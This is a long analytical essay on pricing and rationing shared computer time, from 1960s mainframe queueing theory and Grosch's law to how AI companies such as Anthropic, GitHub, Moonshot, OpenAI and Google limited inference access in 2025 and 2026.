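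Long waits discourage people from joining a queue, but too late to prevent overuse, so the managers who thought queues needed no price were mistaken. Suppose the least valuable of the 90 jobs is worth $50, and that the value of each additional job would fall steadily to $10 at 95 jobs an hour. With free access, arrivals settle at 95, where the 12-minute wait costs a user $10, as much as the last job is worth. The five extra jobs are worth $150 an hour, but they raise the average number of jobs in the system from 9 to 19, which costs users another $500 an hour in delay. The group is $350 an hour worse off, even though each newcomer's job was worth at least as much as their own wait cost them.

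Mendelson looked for this effect at Dartmouth College, which gave its members free access to its computer. In a comparison published by supporters of the policy, the Dartmouth machine did about 30 percent more processing than a similar one at MIT, but its users spent more than three times as many hours at terminals. Mendelson calculated that the extra load had multiplied the average delay by about 2.5. This is weak evidence, because hours at a terminal include thinking and typing, and free access probably encouraged people to linger.

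### Idle time, deficits and profits

A machine that runs at full capacity looks efficient on an annual report, but with random arrivals its queue would grow without limit. How much of the time it should be busy depends on how the value of computing compares with the value of users' time. Mendelson worked out a case in which users' combined outlay on computing, in money and waiting, stays at k dollars an hour whatever the price. For the simple queue, the best utilisation ρ (the share of time the machine is busy) then satisfies

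ρ/(1 − ρ)² = k/v

where v is the cost of delaying one job by an hour. If v is a twelfth of k, the machine should be busy 75 percent of the time. If v equals k, which Mendelson thought a reasonable order of magnitude for interactive systems, the figure is about 38 percent. In the worked example, 90 jobs at $50 each make k equal to $4,500, or 90 times v, and the best utilisation is 90 percent. A large machine with many users can therefore run much fuller than a small one without making anybody wait unreasonably.

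Mendelson's result on budgets was less welcome to accountants. If capacity costs the same per unit at any scale, then at the best size and price

cost of the machine = fees collected + cost of users' delay.

In the example, fees come to 90 × $45, or $4,050 an hour, and delay costs users $450 an hour. The machine therefore costs $4,500 an hour, and the centre loses $450. To break even, its managers would have to charge more, which would turn away jobs worth more than the delay they cause. Mendelson thought the organisation should accept the deficit. A university can do that, but a company that sells inference has no parent institution to cover the loss, so Oliver's objection applies fully to it.

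Telling the centre to make a profit can be worse. A profit-seeking centre with little competition raises its price and also has reason to build less. Mendelson worked through a case where a 1 percent rise in the full price, waiting included, cuts use by about 2 percent. At any given utilisation, the profit-seeking centre builds a quarter of the best capacity. It also leaves twice as large a share of its capacity idle as would be best. If the best utilisation were 90 percent, the centre would choose 80 percent and serve only about a fifth as many jobs.

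When a single machine's speed shrinks with its capacity, the remaining customers get slower service according to the formulas, not the quicker service Mendelson expected them to get in exchange. The system holds 4 jobs on average instead of 9, but the machine is so much slower that the average job takes more than twice as long.

A shortage of AI compute doesn't show that providers are holding back capacity to raise prices. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy would produce the same shortage, and a provider that restricts supply risks losing customers to its rivals. The monopoly result is more worrying where customers have no other provider. Sharpe noted the same danger inside firms, where a computing division can overcharge the other divisions unless they are allowed to buy from outside.

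### Getting users to reveal what time is worth

All these charges depend on v, the value of users' time, and on how much people want the machine. Users know more about both than the administrator does, but may gain by misreporting them. *A Planning and Cost Allocation Procedure for Computer System Management* (Nunamaker and Whinston, 1972) describes how company divisions try to avoid high charges while asking the company to install a large computer. The same division may therefore understate its needs when it is billed and overstate them when the company is choosing equipment.

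Mendelson suggested that a manager could test a price without asking users what their jobs are worth, by charging it for a trial period and measuring how many jobs arrive and how long they take. The least valuable job that still arrives must be worth about the price plus the cost of its wait. If that is more than the cost of all the delay an extra job causes, including its own wait, the price is too high and the manager should lower it. This method works when demand is fairly steady, but it still requires an estimate of v. A business can base that estimate on wages. A university would find v much harder to estimate, because its users differ so widely and often pay from budgets of "funny money".

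In *A Computer Charging Mechanism for Revealing User Preferences within a Large Organization*, Pick and Whinston (1989) designed charges that give users a reason to state their true valuations. They applied the idea both to choosing a computer and to setting priorities among jobs. The best-known method of this general kind charges each person for the loss their request causes others. Suppose two researchers each have a one-hour job, and waiting an hour would cost Ana $80 and Ben $50. Ana goes first and pays $50, the cost of Ben's wait. If she had claimed that waiting would cost her only $40, she would have saved the $50 but lost $80 by waiting. If Ben had claimed $100, he would have gone first and paid $80 to avoid a $50 loss. Neither gains by lying, because a person's statement affects who goes first but not how much that person pays to go first.

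The method works only if the charge has real consequences for the person charged. At ACME, the staff were reluctant to cut off people who had overspent, so Ben could have claimed any figure he liked.

### When willingness to pay is a poor guide

Most of this theory assumes that what a user will pay for computer time shows what the time is worth to everyone concerned. Sharpe stated this assumption openly for internal prices, and admitted that organisations sometimes violate it so badly that questions about internal pricing lose much or all of their relevance.

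The most obvious problem is that budgets are unequal, so a charge can reduce the queue to the right length and still exclude the more valuable jobs. At a charge of $45, a trading firm will run a job worth $60 to it, but a clinic with $30 to spend cannot run one that would bring its patients $200 of benefit.

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, asked when a market price gets a scarce good closer to the people who need it than an equal ration for everyone. Weitzman defined a person's need by how much they would buy compared with others on the same income. Let D be the variance in purchases across the whole population at the price that clears the market, and let N be the variance among people with the same income. The advantage of the price system is then

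2N − D

and an equal ration does better when this is negative. In other words, the ration wins once differences in income account for more than half of the variation in what people buy. A higher market-clearing price strengthens the case for rationing, because the income part of the variance rises with the square of the price. If a shortage doubles the price, that part quadruples.

Weitzman's model is deliberately simple. It treats need and income as unrelated, ignores who receives the money, and compares a price only with the crudest kind of ration, an equal share for everyone. Applied to AI, it gives reasons for both rations and prices. Budgets differ enormously between a student and a bank, which favours rations. But needs also differ enormously. A coding agent can use a thousand times as many tokens as a chat, so an equal ration would give most people far more than they want and some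 people far too little.

A mixed rule may do better than either. Sutherland's auction at Harvard was one, since somebody else set the allowances and bidding decided only who got which hours. When users pay real money, a seller can give discounts to groups with small budgets. Cotton mentioned lower prices for educational customers, and noted that such discounts work only if recipients can't resell to those who pay full price.

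Equal budgets would not solve the whole problem, because people pay only for benefits they receive themselves. Much of the benefit of a medical program goes to patients who don't pay to run it. Checking an AI agent's work also adds load to the machine, and it partly protects people who don't pay for the check. If the price covers only the delay their use causes others, users will buy too little of both. The usual remedies are a subsidy or a reserved share of capacity, and either requires somebody to judge which uses deserve it.

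### From single jobs to batches

An AI provider's chips cost nearly as much idle as busy, so Smidt's argument against average-cost charges applies to them with little change. Mendelson's pricing rule is also fairly general, since it doesn't depend on the exact formula for the queue. But a fixed capacity of 100 jobs an hour poorly describes a machine that serves hundreds of requests together.

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, built a queueing model for such a machine. A request's key-value cache grows as the model reads the input and writes the output, and the machine recovers the memory only at the end. A request with s input tokens and o output tokens therefore uses, over its lifetime, a total amount of memory of roughly

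g = so + o²/2

plus a usually smaller amount for reading in the input. If the memory holds M tokens of cache and each pass through the model takes b seconds, the machine can complete

μ = M / (b × average g)

requests a second. With room for a million tokens and passes of 0.05 seconds, it can handle about 13 requests a second that each have 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If both lengths double, it can handle only about 3.

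When requests arrive faster than μ, the queue grows without limit under any scheduling rule. When they arrive slightly slower, the machine can keep up as long as it admits new requests whenever there is room. Nie and colleagues tested the formula on real processors, and its predictions were typically within 10 percent. Their model covers where the limit lies but not how long people wait just below it, so the minutes in the earlier table don't transfer to AI. The table's general warning still applies, because random bursts of requests cause waits before average demand reaches the limit.

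Pricing has to change as well, because a flat price per token would undercharge long requests, at least when memory is the bottleneck. In this example, the longer request has twice as many tokens but uses four times as much memory over its lifetime. A flat price per request would be worse, because users could combine several questions into one long request, which would reduce the number of requests the machine can serve.

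Batching also changes how much an extra user delays the others. In Epoch AI's example of a 72-chip rack, adding one user to a batch of 100 delays everybody by half a millisecond, or 50 milliseconds in total. Once the batch passes about 870 users, each additional user delays everybody by 1.5 milliseconds, or about 1.3 seconds in total, 26 times as much. The efficient charge is therefore very low while batches have room and rises steeply when they fill. This makes the case for low off-peak prices stronger than it was for mainframes.

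Greenberger's analysis of turns applies here in modified form. A batch advances all its requests together, so a short request does not have to wait for a long one to finish if there is memory for both. Switching overhead returns when memory runs out and the machine has to move a conversation's cache elsewhere. Nie and colleagues ignored this overhead because such moves are rare in practice. Shortest-first scheduling remains difficult for the reason Greenberger gave, and AI models have so far been poor at predicting how many tokens they will use.

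The number of possible users also affects how long the queue can get. Greenberger modelled a fixed number of terminals, each of which sent nothing new while it waited for an answer, so the queue could never be longer than the number of terminals. The simple queue with 100 jobs an hour has no such limit. An AI agent resembles a terminal because it usually can't take its next step until the model replies. But unlike a person at a terminal in 1965, a customer who is tired of waiting for one agent can start a hundred more.

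## How the shortage of computer time ended

The economists who worked out prices for computer time assumed that users had to share a machine. This became less true during the 1970s, as cheap chips let departments, and later individuals, buy their own computers. People who owned a computer didn't have to wait for time on a shared one. Few people expected this in the 1960s, when the usual forecast was that computers would become larger and fewer, and there was a respectable economic argument for it.

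### Grosch's law

Around 1950 Herbert Grosch, who worked with some of the earliest computers, noticed that faster machines did each calculation more cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints the rule as Grosch stated it in 1953: to cut the cost of a calculation to a tenth, you need a machine a hundred times as fast. Such a machine does 100 times the work at a tenth of the cost per calculation, so it costs ten times as much altogether. If S is computing power and C is the machine's total cost,

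cost per calculation ∝ 1/√S, so C ∝ S × 1/√S = √S, and therefore S ∝ C²

Computing power rises with the square of a machine's cost. Suppose ten departments have $100,000 each. If they pool the money, they can buy a $1 million machine that is 100 times as powerful as a $100,000 one, and a tenth of it gives each department ten times the computing it could have bought alone. A manager who let the departments buy their own machines would seem to give up nine-tenths of the computing the money could buy.

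The evidence for the law was weaker than its reputation suggested. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled drawing the line through a few points on scrap paper, with some of the prices "the wildest kind of guesswork". Kenneth Knight later analysed computers from 1944 to 1967 and got a result close to the law, but he had fitted one model to all the years together. The Shape of Code points out that the individual years do not come close to the law. Cotton mentions a critic, Hobbs, who thought the law mainly reflected one big manufacturer's pricing policy. Hobbs offered no data, but Grosch half agreed, writing that the line had fitted for decades partly because manufacturers used it to set prices. The large machine was the better bargain for a buyer in 1965 whatever the cause, but the cause mattered a great deal for the forecast because a new competitor can undercut a pricing policy.

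Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, studied buyers' choices using records of nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms. When the average size of an industry's plants doubled, the average power of its computers rose by only about 35 percent. Selwyn inferred that smaller plants were buying more computer than they needed because large machines were cheaper to run per unit of work. Another possibility is that nobody sold a machine small enough for them.

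### The computer utility

If large machines were so much cheaper, the natural next step was a few enormous ones serving everybody. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) described an "information utility" that would sell computing over wires much as power companies sell electricity. Computation can't be stored, so the utility would need enough machines for the busiest hour. It would also have to write very large programs to run the service. Greenberger thought the large amount of capital required might justify a regulated monopoly. If private companies competed instead, one or two giants would probably dominate. He acknowledged that in the experiments of the time, sharing a machine could multiply the cost of a calculation several times, because users' programs had to be supervised and moved around memory, though new machines might fix that.

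Businesses and regulators took the idea seriously. According to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*, General Electric's managers expected that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power station. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into how computing and communications depended on each other. Selwyn's study grew out of the same debate and asked whether computing was a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Selwyn suspected that the most efficient computer might be larger than any that existed, but thought it was too early to regulate computing as a public utility and that the immediate job was to remove whatever stopped firms from sharing computers.

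IBM made between 69 and 80 percent of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967, and in 1967 its nearest rival had 5 percent. But a 1956 antitrust settlement restricted how IBM could sell computer time. It could run a service bureau, a business that processed other companies' data for a fee, only through a separate subsidiary. The settlement, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995), required the subsidiary to charge prices that reflected all its costs, get IBM machines on the same terms as rival bureaus, and operate without the IBM name. The government wanted to stop IBM from subsidising its own bureau against competitors that also depended on IBM for their machines.

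In 1968 the government decided that two of IBM's time-sharing services fell under this rule, and IBM moved them into the subsidiary. In 1973 IBM settled a lawsuit brought by a competitor, Control Data, by handing over the subsidiary and promising to stay out of the business for six years. IBM began selling remote computing again in 1982. In January of that year, the Justice Department dropped a monopoly suit it had filed against IBM in 1969, according to NWP-history's *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*.

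Antitrust law probably didn't cause the computer utility to fail. General Electric was outside the settlement and believed it had 40 percent of the time-sharing market, yet its time-sharing business had still not made a profit by 1970. Telephone charges were a large part of the problem, since they made the service uneconomic once a terminal was more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Baran observed in *The Coming Computer Utility* that computation was becoming cheap so quickly that communication had become the main limit on sharing a machine. Regulations at the time made this worse by barring separate companies from combining their traffic on one expensive circuit.

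By 1973, before shops sold personal computers, the computer utility had failed to take over. Cotton reported that companies' own computer facilities produced the overwhelming majority of computing services, while time-sharing firms and service bureaus supplied a very small fraction. Cotton still expected networks to correct this, with large centres selling computing wholesale to local retailers.

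### How users left

In *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, King (1984) thought the argument had always been more about control than cost. In many companies the finance department got the first computer, because payroll and accounts were easy to program. Other departments had to run their work on finance's machine, under finance's rules and usually at lower priority. Top managers often responded by setting up an independent data processing department with user committees and internal charges. This ended finance's privileges, but the machine was now further from the people who used it, and even finance lost some say over its own work.

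The minicomputer gave these departments another source of computer time. It was somewhat less powerful than a mainframe but much cheaper, and it could do many of the smaller jobs that had been filling up the mainframe. Ninety-one new companies brought out minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. A department could also buy one in pieces, each cheap enough for a junior manager to approve, while a mainframe needed senior management's approval. Integrated circuits then put a whole processor on a chip. By 1980 a small system with a disk drive, terminal and printer cost less than $6,000, and some departments bought one without telling the central computing staff. Each unit wanted to "control its own destiny", according to an executive quoted in EDP Analyzer's *Distributed Systems and the End User* (1976).

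Astronomers had a more practical complaint about university computer centres. According to a text from National Academies Press, the centres had taken on administrators, students, word processing and games, and spent the gains from better hardware on services for them. Many were charging as much per calculation, after inflation, as they had ten years earlier. A large minicomputer cost about $220,000, while the most powerful scientific machine on the market cost about $10 million, or 45 times as much. By Grosch's law the $10 million machine should have been some 2,000 times as powerful, but benchmarks put it at about 75 times. It was still better value than the minicomputer alone. But a minicomputer with an $80,000 array processor, an add-on for repetitive arithmetic, did about four times as much work per dollar as the $10 million machine. These ratios varied a lot from one kind of problem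 to another.

Grosch argued that a $5,000 minicomputer runs out of numbers to crunch within a second, and that by the time its owner has added disks, memory, printers and software, they have paid for a whole system. King made a similar point, citing the software engineer Barry Boehm's estimates that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955 and that software would cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985. Minicomputers were cheap, but computing with them was not as cheap as their price suggested, and programmers were increasingly the scarce resource.

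Later studies weakened the case for Grosch's law. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among computers of a similar class but not between classes, so a bigger mainframe might beat a smaller mainframe without beating a minicomputer. *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale at all. By then managers could no longer use the price of hardware to justify a central machine.

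The managers of the centre lost mainly the ability to insist on practices they had learned, often expensively, such as keeping backups, documenting programs and forecasting how much capacity a new system would need. A department with its first small computer knew little about these practices. Departments also bought machines that could not easily exchange data, and top managers found it harder to collect comparable figures from them. Usage records became less complete too. SUMEX could send its funder a monthly table of everybody's processor hours because everybody used the same machine, but that table would not have included work done on a computer in somebody's office.

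### Where committees still decide

Some jobs were always too large for a small machine. The $10 million computer in the astronomers' comparison could hold up to 65 megabytes in memory, against 8 for the minicomputer, so a simulation that needed 50 megabytes had to run on the larger machine whatever the price per calculation. The specialised centres that served such work, including the National Center for Atmospheric Research, kept a better reputation among astronomers than the general university centres.

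Supercomputer time is still rationed in much the way the US National Institutes of Health planned for SUMEX in 1973. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60 percent of the available time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Researchers compete for it each year. Panels of scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and specialists check whether its code can use so many processors at once. Applicants regularly ask for more time than the programme has. Scientists with ordinary calculations don't apply, because cheap computers nearby can run them, so committees now ration a smaller share of scientific computing than they once did.

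### How far the comparison with AI goes

A department in 1980 could replace the central machine with one of its own, which was slower but could run the same sort of program. A customer of a leading AI company usually can't do the same, because the company sells answers from its model and keeps the weights. The closest parallel in the older industry was proprietary software. Cotton noted that raw computing time was a competitive business, but that a firm could gain a monopoly by offering a program nobody else had. A user who needed that program still depended on the firm after buying a computer. AI providers also avoid the telephone charges that ruined the computer utility, because sending text to a data centre across the country now costs almost nothing compared with running the model.

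The 1956 settlement is more relevant to AI than the university centres, because those centres had little reason to compete with the researchers they served. IBM sold machines to service bureaus and also ran its own. An AI developer may likewise sell model access to a software company while offering a competing product, and its own researchers use the same chips. The settlement required IBM's service bureau subsidiary to pay what outsiders paid. Equal pricing is a weaker remedy when capacity is short, because it does little for a customer whose request is still in the queue.

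Much of the old rationing also relied on social pressure. SUMEX's staff asked programmers to work at night, and the Stanford AI lab hoped that embarrassment would deter cheating. An agent feels no embarrassment, so any such pressure has to reach the person or company running it. But agents can work at any hour. The doctors who gave up on SUMEX could not come back at three in the morning, whereas a company can run an agent then. Shifting load to quiet hours ought to work better for AI than it did for mainframes, at least for work that nobody is waiting for.

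The biggest difference is that users can now multiply jobs much more easily. A mainframe user could submit the same program a thousand times with different data, but somebody had to write the program, prepare the data and interpret a thousand results. By the late 1970s, a department with spare machine time often had nobody to write software to use it. An agent can do much of that work itself, so a customer who finds one agent useful can start a thousand with little extra labour. People may still need to check the output, and customers have to pay, but the supply of programmers no longer limits demand in the way it did.

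Cheaper computing raised total demand in both cases. Cotton expected demand from existing uses to respond little to price, since a company that has automated its payroll doesn't run it twice because computing got cheaper. But falling costs kept bringing in new uses. Grosch joked that computer memory "is always full, no matter how large it is". The mainframe shortage still ended, because a shortage depends on how much people want at the going price compared with what is available, and small computers became so cheap that their owners could afford to leave them idle. A mainframe manager would not have accepted a machine sitting idle for twenty hours a day, but that spare capacity is why the owner of a personal computer never waits. Nobody can yet afford to leave the chips that run leading AI models idle for that long.

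### Whether small models will play the minicomputer's part

Small open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anybody with suitable hardware can run them, are the obvious candidates for the minicomputer's role. Minicomputers only had to handle smaller jobs, not match the mainframe, and much AI use consists of smaller jobs, such as summarising a document or sorting email. Efficiency gains keep increasing the range of work that smaller models can do. Some users will also accept a worse or more expensive machine to escape another organisation's limits, as many departments did in the 1970s. If enough routine work moved off the shared machines, they would have more capacity for hard tasks.

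The first argument against this is batching, which means serving many requests together. On Epoch AI's example rack, a request served alone takes up nearly 600 times as much machine time as one in a full batch. This saving comes from how the chips work, whereas Grosch's law may have been due a good deal to how IBM set its prices. The owner of a private machine gets the saving only by keeping the machine busy. With 100 requests always in progress, each takes about six times the minimum machine time, and with 400, each takes less than twice the minimum. A company with hundreds of agents could therefore own its hardware without much waste, but one person with one agent could not, at least for a model of the size in this example.

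Private machines also need the same scarce parts. Minicomputer buyers benefited from chips that got cheaper every year, whereas memory has recently become far more expensive. When chips are scarce, a private machine that sits idle most of the day makes the shortage slightly worse for everyone else.

A slow computer eventually reached the same answer as a fast one, but a small model may get the answer wrong even with more time to work on the problem, though the extra time sometimes helps. Tasks that need the strongest model will stay on the shared machines, as the biggest simulations did.

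Rough Type, a technology blog, argues that the supply of a general-purpose technology starts out fragmented, because there are no common standards and no network to distribute it, and that it can take a long time for anyone to exploit the savings from consolidating it. If so, the minicomputer was a temporary response to bad networks, and Greenberger was only early. But this argument can explain away nearly any delay. It also does not easily explain the departments that left the central machine because they disliked depending on it, since a better network would not have changed their minds.

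Small models will probably take over much of the routine work without ending the shortage for the largest models and longest tasks, roughly as has happened with supercomputers. Large open-weight models fit the history less well. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, much as independent service bureaus did with IBM's machines, but their customers still share hardware. These hosts at least have usage records, while only the owner has any for a model that runs on a private machine.

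## How AI companies rationed inference in 2025 and 2026

Small models can't yet do the hardest work, so anyone who needs a leading model depends on the few companies that run one, and on their rules. Those rules changed many times in 2025 and 2026. No leading AI company publishes how it divides its inference compute among customers, products and its own staff, so outsiders have only patchy evidence from company notices to customers, press reports that often rely on anonymous sources, and chip rental prices.

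### Quotas

On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on how much subscribers could use Claude, to start a month later. It already capped their use in any five hours. In an email that VentureBeat quoted, the company blamed customers who ran Claude "24/7 in the background". It also complained of people who shared accounts or resold access. According to the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the weekly limits would affect less than 5 percent of subscribers, and one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

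Anthropic gave the limits in hours, without defining an hour in tokens. Most subscribers to Max 20x, its $200 plan, could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was enough to run between one and three copies continuously. Somebody typing questions would never use that much. Subscribers who reached the limit could buy more at the rates of the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The heaviest users therefore faced a flat fee up to the limit and a per-token charge beyond it.

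In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move work to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour allowance except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, and the extra use did not count towards the weekly limit, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, Anthropic also made subscribers' five-hour allowances run down faster during those same six hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that subscribers learned of this from an employee's thread on X, after days of unanswered complaints. Some heavy users reported hitting a five-hour limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American.

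The employee estimated that about 7 percent of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan, lost the most, while only about 2 percent of Max 20x subscribers would notice a difference. The reduction applied to the free, Pro and Max plans, but not to large business customers. Its effect also depended on time zone. The restricted hours cover the morning in New York and the afternoon in London, but in Tokyo they run from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., so a programmer there could work a normal day without being affected.

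This was peak pricing of the kind Smidt had proposed for mainframes, except that peak use took more of a user's allowance instead of costing more dollars. Two other changes around the same time are harder to classify. Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including an agent program called OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code, its coding agent, had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. A lower default saves compute without turning users away, but users who don't know about it won't know why the answers got worse.

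Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers on the same day that it announced a deal for more machines. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it said it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for all paying plans that day. The list of changes does not mention free users, whom the reduction had also covered. The timing is about the clearest evidence available that a usage limit came from a lack of machines.

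Demand soon exceeded capacity again. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model, and included it in subscriptions for two weeks. Free Press Journal reported that subscribers might then have to pay for it with usage credits until capacity expanded. Anthropic later extended the offer to 19 July, with Fable 5 limited to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance. From 20 July it kept that arrangement for Max and for the premium seats on Team, its plan for small organisations. Pro subscribers got a single $100 credit and then paid API prices. A temporary bonus on all usage ended the same day. This cut ordinary limits by 33 percent, according to The Decoder, so a Max subscriber's Fable 5 allowance also fell by a third.

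Competition may also have influenced these terms. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that Anthropic had planned to remove the model from subscriptions because it was short of compute, and that a competing model from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, forced it to drop the plan. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. If that is right, Max subscribers kept the model because a rival had spare capacity, and Pro subscribers lost it because they were not valuable enough to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan* applies the same division between Max and Pro to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so Pro subscribers pay by use for all three models.

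We can't tell from the notices whether a $200 subscriber could get more work done in late 2026 than in mid-2025. A range of hours on Opus 4 can't be compared with half of an unstated allowance on Fable 5, and Fable 5 can do tasks that Opus 4 could not. Anthropic's estimates of how many people a limit affects are also incomplete, because they count subscribers who reach the limit but not those who held back to avoid it.

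### Closed doors

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells a coding assistant called Copilot that runs models from several developers. On 20 April 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new subscribers to its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans to give existing paying customers better service. Its free plan stayed open, and current users could still upgrade. This was the policy Bell called denied access, except that GitHub's latecomers had to wait about two months to try again instead of an hour.

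GitHub also tightened session and weekly limits for existing customers and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan. Both limits counted tokens, weighted by a multiplier that was higher for more expensive models. Subscribers who reached the weekly limit could continue if they had requests left, but the software then chose the model. GitHub offered refunds to people who wanted to leave. It also began showing subscribers in their editor how close they were to a limit, after admitting that it had explained the limits poorly.

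GitHub gave two reasons for pausing sign-ups. Long sessions with several agents at once threatened to slow the service for everybody, and the plans were losing money. GitHub wrote that it had become common for "a handful of requests to incur costs that exceed the plan price". A company in that position wants fewer subscribers even if half its machines are idle. The way the pause ended suggests pricing mattered a good deal. GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (17 June 2026) described new prompts to upgrade and a way to pay for use beyond the monthly credits, and it mentioned no new machines. But GitHub reopened the plans gradually over a couple of weeks, which makes more sense if it was still watching its load.

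Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in mid-July 2026 and suspended new subscriptions on 19 July. The company said that demand over 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches. Many users had already found the model noticeably slower than its American competitors, so the company was degrading service before it turned new subscribers away. US export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips.

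Moonshot had also promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Other companies could then host the model, so a customer that Moonshot turned away would lose much less. People who were unable to subscribe to Copilot had to use its free plan or a competing assistant.

### A dropped product and a capped customer

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, an app for making short videos from written descriptions. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was doing so "as we focus and compute demand grows" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Ordinary users lost the app on 26 April, but developers who had built on Sora's API had access until 24 September (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

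Video is expensive to generate. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, or about $5.5 billion a year, and quotes an executive who called the economics "currently completely unsustainable". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports the closure in the context of a shortage of processing power at all the leading AI companies. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to close Sora. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), described the closure as one of several steps to focus on business customers and coding before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

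These explanations overlap. A company with plenty of chips might have kept a popular loss-maker for the publicity. When chips are short, every video uses computing time that a business would have paid for, and by then four million developers a week were using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The chips probably went to coding customers and OpenAI's own researchers, but OpenAI has not published how it reassigned them. The losers were people making videos for fun, who were probably paying far less than their use cost, and Disney, whose planned $1 billion investment fell through when the app shut down.

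Providers also limited large customers, in private. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, relayed a Financial Times report of 28 June that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much as Meta wanted. Google's limits affected several clients, Meta particularly severely. Meta, which had used Gemini for tasks including finding scams and removing harmful content, told its staff to use tokens more sparingly and moved more work to its own model, Muse Spark.

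Both companies declined to comment, so nobody outside them knows how large the cap was, what rule Google applied or which customers it served in full. The shortage could have been a pretext for hindering Meta, which competes with Google in advertising and AI, but Google also limited other clients and was itself renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which makes that less likely. Meta may have suffered most because it asked for the most. Comparing the share of its request that each client received would help show whether Google gave its competitors less, but Google has those figures and has no obligation to release them.

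### Paying to be limited less

Heim expected AI companies to move from usage limits to higher prices eventually. Up to late 2026, they mostly combined the two by charging more for larger allowances. GitHub's Pro+ plan had more than five times the limits of Pro. Anthropic's peak-hour rule barely affected its $200 subscribers, who also kept access to Fable 5 when Pro subscribers lost it. None of these plans guarantees that a subscriber's requests will be served first when capacity is full. Customers who pay more get priority only in the sense that their allowances run out later.

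Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a technology analyst, reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent between late August and late November 2026, while the rent for Nvidia's B200, one of its main chips, rose 48 percent. A company that pays more for chips and charges less for tokens is either getting many more tokens from each chip or accepting a smaller margin to keep its customers. The figures don't settle which, but they show that Anthropic, at least, was not rationing inference by raising token prices that autumn.

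### Why Mythos went to so few

Claude Mythos is the most important case for oversight because Anthropic's stated reason for restricting it was unrelated to compute. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic therefore gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. The company did not plan to release the model generally until it had safeguards that could block dangerous outputs.

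Two weeks earlier, a leaked draft of the announcement had included another reason to restrict the model, the cost of serving it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described the draft, which Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. In it, Anthropic stressed the danger of cyberattacks, as it did in the final version, but also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" (quoted in The Decoder) and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release. In the public announcement in April, Anthropic listed prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but did not give serving costs as a reason for the restriction.

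Other parties then pressed the compute explanation. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI, a competitor with an incentive to make the claim, told investors that Anthropic lacked the machines to release the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120. Its objections concerned both security and compute. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

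The two motives should lead to different behaviour. A company short of machines would open access to a model when it gets more machines or the model becomes cheaper to run, and would care how much each customer uses, whoever the customer is. A company worried about misuse would open access when safeguards are ready. It would also refuse unvetted users even if they wanted to make only a few requests, and would keep the version without safeguards closed even when it had spare capacity.

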